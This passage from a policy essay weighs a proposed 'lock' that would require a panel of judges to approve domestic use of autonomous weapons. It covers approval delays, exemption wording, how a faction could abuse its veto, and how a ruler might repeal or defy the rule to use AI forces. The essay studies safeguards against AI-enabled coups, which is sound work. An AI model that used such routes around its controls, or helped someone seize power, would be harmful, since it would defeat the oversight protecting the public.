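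Current American policy leans against giving outsiders the keys. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 bars companies from disabling AI models the government has deployed. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also orders the Pentagon to ensure that autonomous weapons "respect the chain of command". Both rules have good reasons behind them, since no army wants a supplier to switch off its weapons in a battle. But officials could cite them against a lock whose keys belonged to judges, so such a lock would probably need an act of Congress.

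### Would approval take too long?

For some weapons it would. How much delay a country can accept depends on the use:

| Use | Time to decide | Cost of a wrongful refusal | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds | The missile may hit | A commander sets limits in advance |
| Foreign war | Minutes to weeks | A lost target, or danger to troops | Officers approve strikes, and outsiders review campaigns |
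| Domestic use | Usually hours | People do the job instead | An outside panel approves each mission |

The House bill exempts missile defence and any defence system designed to "intercept, deflect, or engage" weapons that someone is using against the country or its armed forces. A government lawyer might try to stretch that wording to cover a system that fires at a man with a rifle in a crowd. An exemption for machines that fire only at objects in flight would be harder to abuse.

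In a foreign war, one panel could not examine every target. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (Just Security). At ten minutes per target, reviewing them would take seven panels working around the clock. In a 2026 Small Wars Journal essay, a hypothetical commander authorises an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour within fixed boundaries. This is much faster than approving each shot, but the commander never sees the individual targets, so it works best where few civilians are present. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) would also allow machines more freedom in urgent missions, but would require human checkpoints when a conflict is about to escalate.

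At home, two hours could still be too long. If a gunman were shooting people in a school, an armed robot might save lives before the judges finished reading. Under this design, the police would have to respond without it, even if more people died as a result. A country could add an exception for someone who is actively killing people, but a ruler who wanted to fire on protesters would then have a reason to claim that one of them was armed.

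### Blocking an elected government

An elected president might reasonably ask why five unelected judges should be able to stop a lawful operation. One answer is that they can only block the use of the machines. They can't order the machines to do anything, and they can't stop the president from sending police or soldiers instead. The Forethought paper warns that AI systems trained to defer completely to a committee could let that committee stage a coup, but a panel that can only refuse doesn't have that power.

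Congress could also overrule the judges by passing a law that authorised a particular deployment. Requiring a two-thirds vote of each house for such a law would add nothing, because Congress could more easily repeal the whole rule.

Filan worried that machines might enforce the law too well. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that automating an army means deciding in advance whom it will support in a constitutional crisis. The judges' lock is one such decision, because it keeps the machines out unless five judges agree, which favours whichever side has more people willing to fight for it.

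A faction might also use the veto to stop lawful operations. Suppose six of the 60 judges refuse everything the president asks for, and the other 54 approve every lawful request. The table compares the harm those six could do with how well each rule stops an abusive request when every judge has an independent 20% chance of refusing it:

| Rule | Lawful requests blocked by the six | Abusive requests blocked |
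|---|---|---|
| All five must consent | 42% | 67% |
| All five, with one appeal to a new panel | 16% | 45% |
| Four of five must consent | 7% | 26% |

The first rule is probably best for domestic use, because the police and soldiers are still available after a refusal. It would give six judges far too much power where people couldn't take over.

The other drawbacks look modest. If each of the sixty judges spent two days a year on training exercises, the total would be 120 working days, about half of one judge's year. A leak would also be more likely than with a standing panel of five, because all sixty would know some secrets. Forethought's policy article acknowledges that rules like these may also slow the adoption of AI, and treats this as a serious drawback because a democracy that falls behind its rivals might not survive to benefit from the safeguards. But a rule limited to domestic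 use would do little to weaken an army abroad.

### If the ruler can repeal the rule

A ruler strong enough to pack the panel may be strong enough to abolish it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they still expect the safeguards to help. Removing some of them requires the agreement of other people, who may resist. A safeguard that causes little inconvenience is also harder to argue against. They add that many leaders who would seize an easy opportunity might never plan a coup from scratch, so a rule that removes the opportunity could stop them even if a determined plotter could defeat it. Powerful people also have a reason to support such rules while nobody knows who will be able to abuse the machines.

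How well this reply works depends on the kind of rule. Directive 3000.09 offers the least protection because the Pentagon can rescind it at any time, according to Forethought's policy article. By law, the secretary of defense must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. But the weapons could be used before Congress is told.

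A statute is harder to remove. Repeal needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, unless the majority changes the Senate's rules. Congress can't stop a later Congress from repealing the law with immediate effect, and a president whose party controls both houses might get it repealed within weeks. Only a constitutional amendment would be more secure, and one is unlikely to pass.

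The president might also ignore the law and order technicians to cut out the chips. That would take fewer people than a repeal, but it would be openly illegal, and the technicians and the officers who launched the drones would know it. Each would have to decide whether to obey, much as soldiers do when a ruler orders them to fire on a crowd. The lock can't make them refuse, but it makes clear that the order is illegal and gives them a little time to think.
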